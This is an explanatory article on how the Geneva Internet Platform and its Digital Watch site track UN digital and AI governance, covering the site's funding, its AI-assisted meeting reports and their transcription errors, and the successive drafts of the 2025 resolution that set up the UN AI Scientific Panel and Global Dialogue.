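# How the Geneva Internet Platform and Digital Watch Track AI Governance at the UN

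## How the platform was founded and what it does, 2014 to 2019

The Geneva Internet Platform (GIP) is a Swiss initiative that helps diplomats follow international negotiations on the internet, data and artificial intelligence. DiploFoundation, a non-profit that trains diplomats, has run it since it launched in 2014. The platform holds briefings and courses in Geneva and publishes Digital Watch, a website at dig.watch that tracks digital policy around the world. Since 2023, much of that tracking has covered the United Nations and its attempts to agree on how to govern AI.

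The platform was founded to address a staffing problem. In Genève internationale's *Interview with Jovan Kurbalija, Director of the DiploFoundation* (2014), Kurbalija, who also heads the GIP, counted more than a hundred venues that dealt with some aspect of internet policy. Within a few kilometres of his office, the World Trade Organization discussed e-commerce, the UN Human Rights Council discussed online privacy, and two UN agencies handled telecommunications and intellectual property. He argued that even large players with big staffs could not keep track of it all. According to the Geneva Internet Platform's *About GIP*, small states find this harder, and some cannot afford a permanent mission in Geneva.

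AI has since added more initiatives for countries to follow. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by a United Nations expert advisory body, found that seven countries were party to every AI governance effort in its sample and that 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. The figures measure which countries joined these efforts rather than which could follow them, but the countries left out are largely those the GIP set out to serve.

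### Diplo, the GIP and Digital Watch

DiploFoundation (Diplo), the GIP and Digital Watch are easy to confuse, partly because the same people work under all three names. Diplo is an organisation with offices in Malta, Geneva, Belgrade and Washington. It teaches courses for officials, does research and builds its own AI tools, including the DiploAI system. The GIP is a Diplo project. The Swiss authorities fund it and steer it through a committee made up of the Swiss foreign ministry, the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) and the canton of Geneva. The GIP publishes Digital Watch. Diplo's staff and its network of outside experts therefore produce Digital Watch's articles on UN negotiations for a project that answers to the Swiss government, which has its own seat in those negotiations.

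Diplo is by far the oldest of the three. Kurbalija, a former diplomat with a background in international law, set up a Unit for Information Technology and Diplomacy at the Mediterranean Academy of Diplomatic Studies in Malta in 1992, according to *Jovan Kurbalija*, a speaker profile from the regional internet policy forum SEEDIG. The governments of Malta and Switzerland established Diplo as an independent foundation in 2002 to help small and developing states take part in international negotiations.

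The Swiss foreign ministry commissioned a study of Geneva's internet policy scene in 2012, and on 8 April 2014, after almost three years of discussions, the Swiss authorities and Diplo launched the GIP. Astruc (2014), in *Geneva Internet Platform Launches*, reported from the event for the news service Intellectual Property Watch. The Swiss ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Alexandre Fasel, credited the idea to Ruedi Noser, a member of parliament, and Walter Steinlin, who chaired the federal innovation commission. Twenty diplomats were already taking the first course to prepare for NETmundial, a global meeting on internet governance in São Paulo later that month. Diplo also showed a text-mining tool that it had run on all 188 written submissions to that meeting. The tool counted keywords and classified each use as positive or negative, and Diplo's analysts used the results to predict where participants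 would agree and disagree.

The GIP launched in April 2014. In May, Kurbalija was still planning the Geneva Internet Conference for September, so Digital Watch's *Launch of the Geneva Digital Atlas* is wrong to credit the conference with setting the platform in motion.

### Neutrality and the Swiss interest

Everyone at the launch stressed neutrality. Fasel promised an impartial space where all sides would feel confident, and Kurbalija told Genève internationale that the GIP could not accept money with conditions attached. A reader commenting under Astruc's article praised Diplo's work but argued that rich and poor countries had been fighting over control of the internet for years, and that such a platform would eventually have to take sides, starting with the right to privacy.

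Switzerland's second, openly stated aim for the launch was to affirm Geneva as the world centre of internet governance. Parliament supported the same aim. Bühlmann (2024), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, describes a motion from the Liberal group to position Switzerland as an international platform for internet governance, part of a wider effort to raise Geneva's profile. Both chambers passed it without opposition, the second in March 2015. That same month, a senior Swiss diplomat, Jürg Lauber, gave a talk in Bern titled "GIP a showcase of Swiss multilateral diplomacy", according to the programme in Digital Watch's *Geneva Internet Platform* (2015).

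The two aims are usually compatible. Explaining a draft resolution to a Pacific island's delegation helps the island without harming Geneva's reputation. The aims could conflict when states argue over where a new UN body should sit or which city should host a summit, because the funder has a stake in the answer. The GIP now invites visitors to its home page, *Where Technology Meets Humanity*, to follow the lead-up to the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. This is a reason to check a second source on such questions, though it is not evidence of slanted reporting.

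### Money, staff and readers

The only published figure for the GIP's own funding dates from its first months, when Kurbalija put the contribution from the foreign ministry and OFCOM at below half a million Swiss francs a year, in addition to in-kind support from Diplo. Later accounts cover Diplo as a whole, without separate figures for the GIP or Digital Watch. DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives total income of €3.15 million, up from €2.86 million in 2023, and a surplus of about €96,000. Other money comes from the European Union, the Ford Foundation, the Maltese government and, until mid-2024, the US mission in Geneva, mostly for particular courses and projects. In Digital Watch's *Open forum* (2015), Tereza Horejsova, then the GIP's coordinator, described Diplo as "a project financed organisation" that therefore did not fully control its own plans.

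Diplo listed 51 staff and associates for 2024, a figure that again covers all its work. Digital Watch had 262,238 active users in 2022, 451,213 in 2023 and 798,000 in 2024. The annual report gives the 2024 increase as 57%, but the user counts work out to 77%. This is most likely a copying error, since 57% is the correct growth rate for Diplo's other website and the same sentence appears under that site's table. The counts include anyone who visited the site. Nobody has published how many of those users are diplomats, or whether the site changed what any of them did in a negotiation.

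### What the observatory contains

The GIP launched Digital Watch on 28 September 2015 with the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. The society's chapters in many countries were to supply local knowledge. The Internet Society (2015) announced Digital Watch as a "neutral one-stop-shop" that covered 42 policy issues, 158 organisations, 335 treaties and other instruments, and 291 events at launch, with 1,638 cross-links between them. The Internet Society was still a partner in 2016, but the footer of Digital Watch now lists only the Swiss Confederation and the canton of Geneva as supporters.

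Cross-links are central to the site's design. Digital Watch sorts more than 50 issues into seven "baskets", using a version of a classification of internet policy that Kurbalija worked out in 1997: infrastructure, cybersecurity, human rights, legal, economic, development and sociocultural. A diplomat preparing to speak on data protection can read an overview on that issue's page and follow links to the relevant treaties, the organisations involved and the next meeting. Michael Kende, an economist who surveyed the city's role for a Geneva foundation, included the GIP's map of issues as an annex in *Internet Governance in International Geneva* (2020). The scheme is dated, since none of the seven baskets is for AI. Digital Watch's *DiploFoundation* explains that Diplo's experts deal with this by noting what AI means for each of the other issues.

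Around the issue pages the editors keep several kinds of material that move at different speeds:

- **News updates** are short items on the day's developments. The team published more than 3,000 in 2024, or about eight a day.
- **Process pages** follow one negotiation from start to finish and collect its drafts and dates. The Global Digital Compact (GDC), the UN agreement on digital cooperation of 2024, has one.
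- **The calendar** lists past and coming events and public consultations.
- **Event reports** summarise individual sessions at conferences. In the early years rapporteurs wrote them by hand.
- **Newsletters** come out weekly and monthly. The monthly one also appears in French, with help from the organisation of French-speaking countries.

The process pages are usually the place to start for a reader who wants to know what a UN text says, because they lead to the documents themselves. News updates provide only summaries, and event reports summarize what people said at the event.

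The platform also holds monthly briefings, where a person guides the audience through developments. These began as hour-long reviews of the past month, held on the last Tuesday in Geneva and online, and local groups elsewhere joined from 2016. Technology attachés at Geneva's missions also meet informally in a smaller group. In February 2024 they went through the interim report of the UN's advisory body on AI, and in April the first draft of the GDC. Diplo counted more than 60 briefings and consultations that year. These meetings are probably the part of the platform's work that serves a two-person mission best, because diplomats can ask questions, but there is little public record by which to judge them.

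The Geneva Digital Atlas, which the GIP launched on 30 November 2020, is organised around the city's organisations rather than issues. It profiled almost 40 of them, covering the processes each one runs and the main documents it has produced. The GIP built monthly themed "tours" around the atlas through 2021, and a major update followed in late 2023.

### Who edits it

Three people matter most for the policy coverage. Sorina Teleanu is Diplo's Director of Knowledge and the GIP's contact person. Stephanie Borg Psaila is Director of Digital Policy. Andrijana Gavrilović is an editor of Digital Watch and Head of Diplomatic and Policy Reporting, and has coordinated that reporting since 2019. The 2024 staff list gives all three these titles. The GIP's contact page still lists Teleanu's title and Digital Watch's *Team* page still lists Gavrilović's, but the 2024 list is the latest confirmation of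 Borg Psaila's. Horejsova, who presented much of the early work, no longer appears on the 2024 list.

Vladimir Radunović, who demonstrated the text-mining tool in 2014, directs the cybersecurity programmes, and Jovan Njegić heads the AI and data team. Outside contributors cover particular subjects, and some are active in the field they cover. Amrita Choudhury, for example, is president of the Internet Society's Delhi chapter. Thomas Schneider, who is on Diplo's list of lecturers and fellows, is also the director of international affairs at OFCOM, which sits on the GIP's steering committee.

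### The UN bodies it follows

Most of the processes that Digital Watch tracks trace back to one summit. Governments met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005 to discuss the digital divide, but ended up arguing about who should run the internet, particularly the role of the United States. Kende recounts that they could not agree, so they left the existing arrangements in place and created an annual forum to continue the discussion. The names below recur throughout the coverage.

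| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) | The summit of 2003 and 2005. WSIS+20 is the UN's review of its results twenty years on. |
| WSIS Forum | A yearly meeting in Geneva on progress since the summit. |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | The UN agency for telecommunications, which hosts the WSIS Forum. |
| Internet Governance Forum (IGF) | The UN's annual open meeting on internet policy. It negotiates no binding text. |
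| Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) | A UN commission that reviews how far countries have carried out the summit's goals. |
| High-level Advisory Body on AI | The expert group behind *Governing AI for Humanity*. |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Forty experts who assess the evidence on AI each year. |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A forum for governments and others, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. |

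### The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation

In July 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a panel to propose how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference of the Panel* asked for twenty members serving in a personal capacity and gave them nine months. Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, chaired the panel. Its members included Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers; the economist Jean Tirole; and Doris Leuthard, a former president of Switzerland.

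Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, and Kurbalija led the small secretariat as executive directors, according to the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. SEEDIG's profile from that period refers to Kurbalija's posts at Diplo and the GIP in the past tense, so he seems to have stepped down from them while he served. By November 2020 he was head of the GIP again.

The Panel delivered *The Age of Digital Interdependence* on 10 June 2019. (Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* gives the date as 10 July, which is wrong; UN News' *UN makes ‘declaration of digital interdependence’, with release of tech report* (2019) covered the release in June.) One of its recommendations dealt with AI, which it called "autonomous intelligent systems". It said that designers should build these systems so that people can explain the systems' decisions and answer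 for their use, and that audits and certification schemes should check them against engineering and ethical standards. The Panel also set one firm limit, that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines." It did not name a body to run the audits or say what would happen to a system that failed one.

Two weeks later the GIP gathered more than 80 people in Geneva to discuss how to carry out the recommendations. According to Digital Watch's account, participants stressed that the GIP's neutrality would be an asset in that work. The editors likened their database of over a thousand digital policy mechanisms to the "help desks" that the Panel had recommended. They name Kurbalija as co-director of the secretariat but do not mention that he had founded the organisation behind the website. The account of the recommendations is sound and quotes them at length, but its views on how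 well the Panel did and how much the GIP could contribute are those of an interested party.

The Panel's proposals on institutions lasted longer than its proposals on audits. It urged Guterres to open consultations on new mechanisms for digital cooperation, suggested a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation" for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, and raised the possibility of a technology envoy. No such commitment was made in 2020, but that June Guterres issued a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which built on the Panel's recommendations and on eight rounds of consultation, one of them on AI. It called for global cooperation on AI that is trustworthy, safe and grounded in human rights. Guterres appointed Gill as his Envoy on Technology on 10 June 2022, according to the United Nations' *Highlights of the Noon Briefing by Stephane Dujarric* (2022). The proposal for shared digital commitments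 returned in the United Nations' policy brief *A Global Digital Compact*, and member states adopted the GDC in September 2024.

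## How AI-assisted reporting replaced note-takers, 2015 to 2026

Digital Watch has covered the IGF since 2015, and for most of that time people sat in the sessions, took notes and wrote the reports. Andrijana Gavrilović, a former rapporteur, described the routine in a talk at the forum's 2024 meeting, for which the IGF (2024) published captions. A session lasted an hour and a half and took another two hours to write up. Rapporteurs sometimes wrote three reports a day, but Gavrilović put the practical limit at two. The sentences in the third report didn't make much sense, and the writer sometimes could not remember what one meant when an editor asked. Around ten sessions ran at once, so a small team had to miss most of them.

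The shift to AI-assisted reporting came in 2023. Early that year, Diplo held an online debate on whether AI would take over diplomatic reporting, and its AI team showed a summary that software had partly produced during the debate. Höne wrote what Diplo called the "human" version, *Will AI take over diplomatic reporting (WebDebate #56 summary)* (2023). In September, staff and software covered the UN General Assembly's annual debate together. Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) reported that 39 speeches mentioned AI and that digital topics made up 2.51% of the words spoken.

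At the IGF later that year, DiploAI was writing session reports. Diplo had trained the system on its earlier reporting, including the note-takers' work. (Documents on the Security Council project, discussed below, call the system DiploGPT.) The first results were hard to read. Digital Watch's *Bottom-up AI and the right to be humanly imperfect* (2023), for example, uses the phrase "an assemblage of sentiments" at the start of its summary of Sorina Teleanu's remarks.

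### From recording to report

Diplo now records each session itself and transcribes the recording with speech-to-text software. The transcript is ready in 20 to 30 minutes and usually fills 17 or 18 pages, sometimes 30. Gavrilović considers it more complete than the IGF's own captions, because a person types those live and cannot keep up with a fast speaker. The captions of the 2024 talk, for example, twice render the diplomatic term "silence procedure" as "science procedure".

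A person then marks where each speaker starts and stops, and adds the names. Without this step, the software could report the ideas in a discussion but not who held them. A language model writes a summary of about 1,000 words, followed by a breakdown of each speaker's arguments. It also compares the speakers and lists where they agreed, where they disagreed, which remarks stood out and what they might discuss next. Kurbalija warned the audience that "agreement" here means only that two people's statements had something in common, not that they had negotiated anything.

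The same material goes into a knowledge graph, a network in which speakers and topics are points and the relations between them are lines. Diplo merges the session graphs into one for the day and eventually one for the whole forum. A delegate interested in AI and indigenous languages can then find someone who raised the subject in a different room.

Each morning subscribers receive a digest of the previous day. DiploAI processes all the transcripts, and Gavrilović, Teleanu and Kurbalija add the points they find interesting. Labels show which parts were written by people and which by AI. A chatbot answers questions about the event and links to the sessions it draws on. In 2025 the team added updates on topics each participant had chosen. Digital Watch's *IGF 2025 Highlights by DiploAI and experts* (2025) describes these updates as "expert-verified". The IGF Secretariat and the Norwegian government,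 which hosted that year's forum, were partners in the coverage.

Gavrilović said the system can produce 50 session reports a day. At two reports per person, that would have taken 25 rapporteurs. Staff still do the marking and cleaning, which Kurbalija admitted was "not particularly exciting", and choose what goes into the digest. The full session reports get much less human attention than the digest, which affects how far readers can trust each.

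### How retrieval and annotation limit invention

Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible statements that have no basis. Diplo's main defence is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When someone asks the chatbot a question, the software first searches the transcripts and Diplo's document collection for relevant paragraphs. It then sends these with the question to a language model, which uses them to write an answer with references. Kurbalija said in 2024 that Diplo was using about 12 language models, some built in-house and others from OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers. He also said that everything was open source, which does not fit that list. A Plus for Peace, a Swiss government site about the country's seat on the UN Security Council, more accurately describes the system as a mix of proprietary and open-source parts.

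Diplo's staff and teachers have been annotating the documents for almost 25 years. They highlight a passage and write a comment on it, perhaps for a colleague who works on cybersecurity. Kurbalija counted half a million of these annotations. He contrasted them with the labelling that large AI companies outsource, where workers mark a picture as a cat or a bicycle. Explaining a clause in the Global Digital Compact takes someone who knows the negotiations. The comments give the model context that the text lacks. Kurbalija estimated that a large company would need three to five years to build a comparable collection, though he gave no basis for the figure.

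Diplo can also lower a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how often it chooses less probable words. Kurbalija said the team relies on this less and less, because a very low temperature makes the model leave out useful content.

RAG is a sensible method, but it protects against only some errors. A model that answers from a transcript will repeat the transcript's mistakes, and its reference will point the reader to the same wrong words. The model can also misread a correct passage or leave out the one that mattered. Kurbalija made a stronger claim for knowledge graphs, saying that their logical structure makes hallucination "almost impossible". That seems too strong when software builds the graph from the same transcripts.

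### The Security Council pilot

Diplo's most ambitious test covered Security Council meetings, which were outside its usual field. Switzerland held an elected seat on the Council in 2023 and 2024 and wanted to make its meetings easier to follow. The Council met for about 600 hours in 2023. UN Web TV streams the public meetings live, but the official records are long PDF files that can take several weeks to appear. A Plus for Peace argued that AI could help most where a delegation had few people to read these records.

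The Swiss and Diplo chose ten meetings held between January 2023 and October 2024. All touched on *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief by Guterres, and one was the Council's first debate on AI. They prepared DiploGPT with the brief and the official transcripts of roughly 20 Council meetings. That is far too little text to train a language model from scratch, so the "training" probably meant adapting existing models and giving them reference material.

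According to Digital Watch's *Just-in-time reporting from the UN Security Council*, experts on the Council helped to identify more than 400 topics, which became a classification for peace and security, and commented on about ten successive versions of the question-and-answer module. Each meeting's report included a transcript, summaries by speaker and theme, a knowledge graph and answers to set questions. A chatbot covered all 583 speeches, which came from 185 speakers and totalled 396,172 words. Diplo aimed to report on two meetings in October 2024, one on science and one on women, peace and security, "just in time" rather than months later.

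Digital Watch's account describes the results as accurate and diplomatically relevant, but it gives no test scores, and its writers worked for the organisation that built the system. The pilot's output is public, so anyone can check it.

### How reliable the reports are

At the IGF in 2024, a policy analyst asked Kurbalija how Diplo dealt with hallucination. He replied that it was "very, very minimal", that he had not noticed any himself, and that listeners should tell him if they did. He added that some hallucination is built into any AI model of this kind and that diplomats should have the final say. In the same session, he said Diplo would probably set up a company in Geneva to sell the service to the UN, the European Union and governments, which gives him a commercial interest in the answer.

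The site's notices are more cautious. The 2023 IGF reports carried a warning that their accuracy "cannot be guaranteed". Digital Watch's *Unlocking UN Security Council meetings with AI*, the pilot's main page, tells readers to check the content against the official record or the video. A newer notice, on Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026), says Diplo presents the material "as-is, including potential errors".

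Diplo does not seem to have published an error rate for its transcripts or summaries. Other organisations in Geneva do measure this. Dewan, Ziemski and colleagues (2023), in *Developing automatic verbatim transcripts for international multilingual meetings*, describe how the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, tested the system that replaced its handmade verbatim reports. They used the word error rate, which compares a machine transcript with a correct one:

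word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

An error rate of 1% would be very good for a meeting with many accents, but it would still leave almost 4,000 errors in a collection the size of the Security Council pilot. The error rate also counts every error equally, whether it affects "the" or "not". WIPO therefore ran a separate test on specialist terms and asked linguists to sort errors into minor ones and "disruptive" ones, which change or remove an important word such as a name, a number or a verb.

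The pilot page gives the total length of the ten meetings as 201,221.25 minutes, but the unit should be seconds. The page's own breakdown of 2 days, 7 hours, 53 minutes and 41 seconds adds up to 201,221 seconds, which means the speakers averaged a normal 118 words a minute. If the figure were in minutes, the meetings would have lasted almost 140 days and the speakers would have averaged two words a minute. Digital Watch's separate article on the pilot repeats the mistake, so whoever prepared it copied the number without checking it.

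The quotations are a bigger concern because a diplomat might reuse them. These examples come from the pilot page and from the January 2026 page, which covers an hour-long webinar where Kurbalija gave his forecast for the year.

| Page | Printed words | What the speaker probably said |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council pilot | "banish anger" | banish hunger |
| Security Council pilot | "without the exclusion of all its members" | without the inclusion of all its members |
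| Security Council pilot | "building the digital divide" | bridging the digital divide |
| Security Council pilot | "Economic and Security Council" | Economic and Social Council |
| Security Council pilot | "into ALIA" | inter alia |
| January 2026 forecast | "Cloudy", "Anthropic Cloud" | Claude, Anthropic's AI model |
| January 2026 forecast | "ChargePT" | ChatGPT |
| January 2026 forecast | "knowledge seldom" | knowledge serfdom |

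The official text confirms the first error: in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) called for AI that can "banish hunger". The other errors are inferred from context, and a speaker or interpreter may have made one or two of them. Most would not mislead anyone who knows the field, but the second could, because it reverses the meaning of a statement by the representative of Switzerland, which paid for the project.

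A language model can correct some of these errors when it writes the summary. On the January page, the model corrected the transcript's "knowledge seldom" to "knowledge serfdom" in the list of follow-up questions. But it left "Anthropic Cloud" uncorrected in the session report, in a quotation where it had corrected the name of ChatGPT.

Errors about who said what are harder to spot. The pilot page attributes to Guterres a proposal for a new UN entity to govern AI, but in the official text he welcomed calls "from some Member States" for such a body. In a negotiation, it matters who proposed an idea. The January page credits the moderator, Su Sonia, with Kurbalija's worry that students who use AI for essays lose their critical thinking. It also puts a paraphrase of his remark in quotation marks and lists the point among those on which both agreed. In the transcript below, one of the moderator's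 questions to "Jovan" appears under Kurbalija's name, so the human labelling of speakers had also failed there.

The reports can also get names wrong in the same way. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*, which covers a later Council meeting about AI, lists a New York University professor called Jacob T. Schwartz among the people speakers mentioned. This is apparently the name of the professorship held by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher.

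The standard format also causes problems. Every report has a section for disagreements, and the software filled it in for the January webinar even though that was a friendly interview with hardly any. One "unexpected" difference pairs Kurbalija's comment on European regulation with the moderator's comment on AI companions, which is a separate subject, and the explanation beneath it is blank. A reader who knows the speakers will ignore this, but the same error in a report on two governments could send a diplomat looking for a dispute that does not exist.

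Omissions are the hardest errors to detect, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Early in the webinar, Kurbalija said he had deliberately left AI agents off his list of important developments for 2026, and he explained why when a participant asked later. This prediction, one of his clearest and most testable, is in the transcript but not in the summary, the key points, the session report or the list of his arguments.

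Few of these errors are strictly hallucinations, so Kurbalija's claim could be true even if the reports are often wrong. It is unclear whether the old method was better. Tired rapporteurs forgot or left out details, and nobody has published a comparison of their reports with the new ones. One clear advantage of the new reports is that the full transcript is on the same page. Every problem with the January summary was found by reading that transcript.

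### What diplomats say, and what silence means

Diplomats have mostly welcomed the tools for routine work. Eugenio Garcia of Brazil's foreign ministry told the IGF audience that as a young diplomat he sat in the General Assembly hall summarising speeches for his capital, and that he was glad to see this change. Kurbalija said diplomats can also ask the chatbot which presidents mentioned an issue in their speeches, then call those countries' missions and suggest an initiative. He knew of two cases where this had happened.

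In the 2023 debate that Höne summarised, Umej Bhatia, Singapore's ambassador in Geneva, said that "diplomats in the loop" would always have to check such reports for mistranslations and double meanings. He warned that AI texts can sound authoritative without having any substance. Liz Galvez, a former British diplomat, said software could take over much of the factual reporting, since most speeches repeat known positions, but not the analysis, which depends on political judgement and on what trusted contacts say off the record.

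A transcript also cannot record what a delegation chose not to say. The analyst who asked about hallucination raised this too, since diplomats sometimes send a message by keeping quiet. Kurbalija conceded the point, saying that AI works from input and that Diplo was "faking" silence by presuming that a country that does not complain has no objection. That presumption is correct under a silence procedure, in which the chair circulates a text with a deadline and the text passes unless someone objects in time. Elsewhere it is risky, because a delegation may be waiting for instructions, avoiding a quarrel with an ally or saving its objection for a private meeting. Counting such a country among a proposal's supporters would be worse than leaving it out of the report.

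Diplo was also building a tool for square brackets, which negotiators put around wording they have not agreed on. It would show, for example, how a draft would read if everyone accepted all the changes that EU members wanted. Software suits this task better, because the positions are already in writing.

### The UN's own transcripts

The UN has been working on automatic transcripts for several years. UN Geneva adapted WIPO's speech recognition for its own conferences and offered the transcripts without human editing, at first in English, French and Spanish. By July 2026 a much broader service, UN Transcripts, covered public meetings of the Security Council, the General Assembly, the Human Rights Council and other intergovernmental bodies. The UN calls this service a public preview.

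The service transcribes the original audio and each channel of the UN's human interpreters, so readers get all six official languages without machine translation. A second model identifies speakers from the chair's introductions, the voices and the list of participants, if there is one. Readers can search for a phrase across meetings, jump to that moment in the video, and download the text in a format meant for language models. The data file for one Council meeting lists the commercial speech model that produced it. When a researcher at the 2024 IGF asked Diplo for this kind of detail, Kurbalija promised to add it, but the notice on the January 2026 page still lists only DiploAI.

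The UN's transcripts have the same weaknesses as Diplo's. UN Transcripts' *Setting the Scene*, which covers the opening of the Global Dialogue in Geneva, contains the garbled phrase "over 50 1,600 written contributions" and spells a performer's name three ways. The UN tells users not to cite the transcripts as authoritative and refers them to the official records.

Diplo is therefore no longer the only source of quick transcripts of UN meetings, and anyone can paste the UN's text into a chatbot and ask for a summary. Digital Watch still has wider coverage in one respect, because the UN service concentrates on intergovernmental meetings and most IGF sessions are not intergovernmental. Its topic labels are also more useful for comparing meetings. A fixed classification like the one from the Security Council pilot lets a reader follow a subject from one meeting to the next, while the UN's software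 creates new labels each time. The rest of what Digital Watch adds comes from its staff, who choose what goes into the daily digests and link a day's speeches to the drafts and earlier decisions behind them. The UN's link to the video is now the quickest way to check a speaker's exact words.

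## What Digital Watch recorded of the UN's AI negotiations, 2023 to 2026

Digital Watch compared successive drafts of the August 2025 General Assembly resolution that set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and explained the changes, which a transcript cannot show. CADE, a civil society project in which Diplo takes part, published summaries of the same drafts. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) credits Digital Watch with the running updates, so the two sites are not independent sources, and the UN's own documents are a better check on both.

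### The Advisory Body and the Compact

The idea of a scientific panel came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres convened in 2023. Minkara (2026), on a page of the UN's Washington information centre, calls the Panel the direct product of one of the advisory body's recommendations. Digital Watch's session report *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* lists the body's proposals as a global AI capacity network, a scientific panel and "mechanisms to foster inclusive AI development". The last phrase is vague, and a delegate would need the original report to find out what it meant.

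Digital Watch covered the Global Digital Compact in much more detail. Its *Global Digital Compact* (2024) presents the complete first revision, from May 2024, as a "reading" by Sorina Teleanu. That draft proposed a Scientific Panel on AI and Emerging Technologies and an International Contact Group on AI Governance, in which government experts on AI safety would meet once a year. When member states adopted the Compact in September, the Panel covered only AI and the contact group had become a Global Dialogue.

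The May draft also asked the Secretary-General to set up a fund for AI skills, computing capacity and data, with $100 million at its launch in 2025. The August 2025 resolution omits the fund. It asks the Secretary-General to support the Panel and Dialogue "within existing resources" and encourages donors to help developing countries attend.

### Six versions of one resolution

The President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, to co-facilitate the talks. United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) dates the first consultation to 17 January 2025. Delegations went through the zero draft five times before the co-facilitators replaced it. Almost every version changed who would choose the scientists and what governments would eventually have to agree on.

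| Version | Date in 2025 | Who chooses the Panel | Planned outcome on AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | A co-chairs' summary of each Dialogue |
| Rev1 | 15 May | A 20-member appointment committee | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Rev2 | 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the Assembly appoints them | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact |
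| Rev3 | 24 June | As in Rev2, with at most two members per nationality | A separate Assembly resolution |
| Rev4 | 17 July | As in Rev2, with at most two per affiliation | A negotiated declaration |
| Adopted text | 26 August | As in Rev2, with at most two per nationality or affiliation | "Common understandings" |

According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the zero draft split the Panel into 20 experts, who would have controlled the research, and 40 advisers, who would have contributed to it. Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), from civil society groups, objected to a "government-centric approach" and warned that the Dialogue could duplicate existing forums. An Oxford submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), quotes the draft as asking for assessments of AI's "opportunities,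 risks, capabilities, and impacts". The word "capabilities" is missing from CADE's summary of Rev1 and from every later text. The omission has made little difference so far, because the Panel's first report still covers advances in AI.

Rev1 would have created the Plenary on AI, a standing forum for governments. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the Plenary would have been a subsidiary of the General Assembly, meeting twice a year to comment on the Panel's work and decide when and where to hold each Dialogue. It would also have elected half of the committee that appointed the Panel's scientists, which would have given governments some control over the Panel's membership.

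Less than three weeks later, Rev2, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dropped the Plenary and the committee and had the Secretary-General choose names for the panel through an open call. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) covered this well. It also reported that the co-facilitators had removed the names of the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office from the clause on staff support. But it left out the plan for a chapter on AI governance in the Compact's review. It also gave 2025 as Rev1's target for the first Dialogue, but that date comes from the zero draft, and CADE's own page on Rev1 gives 2026.

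Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) began with the resolution's limit to non-military AI. Digital Watch was right to treat this explicit limit as new, because Rev2 had mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. It also noted the ban on UN employees, the cap on nationalities and the change from encouraging candidates to disclose conflicts of interest to requiring it. It described the new wording on the review as "more precise", which understated the change. Rev2 had provided for the Assembly to review the Panel and Dialogue in 2027, but the United Nations text of Rev3 allowed it to decide whether their terms of reference continued.

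Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated Rev4 on 17 July as the "final draft" and put it under a silence procedure that ended at 1 p.m. the next day. The Assembly adopted a different text almost six weeks later, so the silence apparently did not hold. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) correctly called the new paragraph 8, on a negotiated declaration, the main change. It was weaker on the rest of the United Nations text:

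- Rev3 had told the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to candidates whom member states nominated. Rev4 dropped this, and CADE did not report it.
- Rev4 extended the non-military limit from the resolution to all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. CADE did not report that either.
- CADE thought that changing "shall contribute" to "will contribute" strengthened the paragraph on helping countries build AI capacity. "Shall" is normally the firmer word in UN drafting, and the paragraph's opening verb had also gone from "decides" to "stresses".

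The UN General Assembly's adopted text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), brought back the nominations and combined the two caps on membership. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to its records.

### What a diplomat learns from the drafts

The adopted resolution asks the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to hold consultations and "agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The drafts show that this wording is a compromise. In just over two months, the co-facilitators tried a declaration, a chapter, a resolution and another declaration, and CADE reported that the idea of a resolution was contentious. A delegation that asks for a declaration in 2027 would reopen that argument and could face resistance.

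The comparisons also show that states cared about who would select the scientists. Rev2 and Rev3 included nominations by governments, Rev4 removed them, and the adopted text restored them. That history helps explain why a nomination caused trouble when the Assembly appointed the Panel.

None of the comparisons identifies the delegations behind a change. A small mission would know from them that the resolution on AI governance had failed, but would have to ask others who had blocked it.

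### How the Assembly chose the Panel

Digital Watch's news items are much less detailed than its comparisons. One item, *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*, reported that Guterres had put forward 40 experts from more than 2,600 applications. Despite the word "formed" in the headline, the General Assembly had not yet appointed anyone, as the article's first sentence makes clear.

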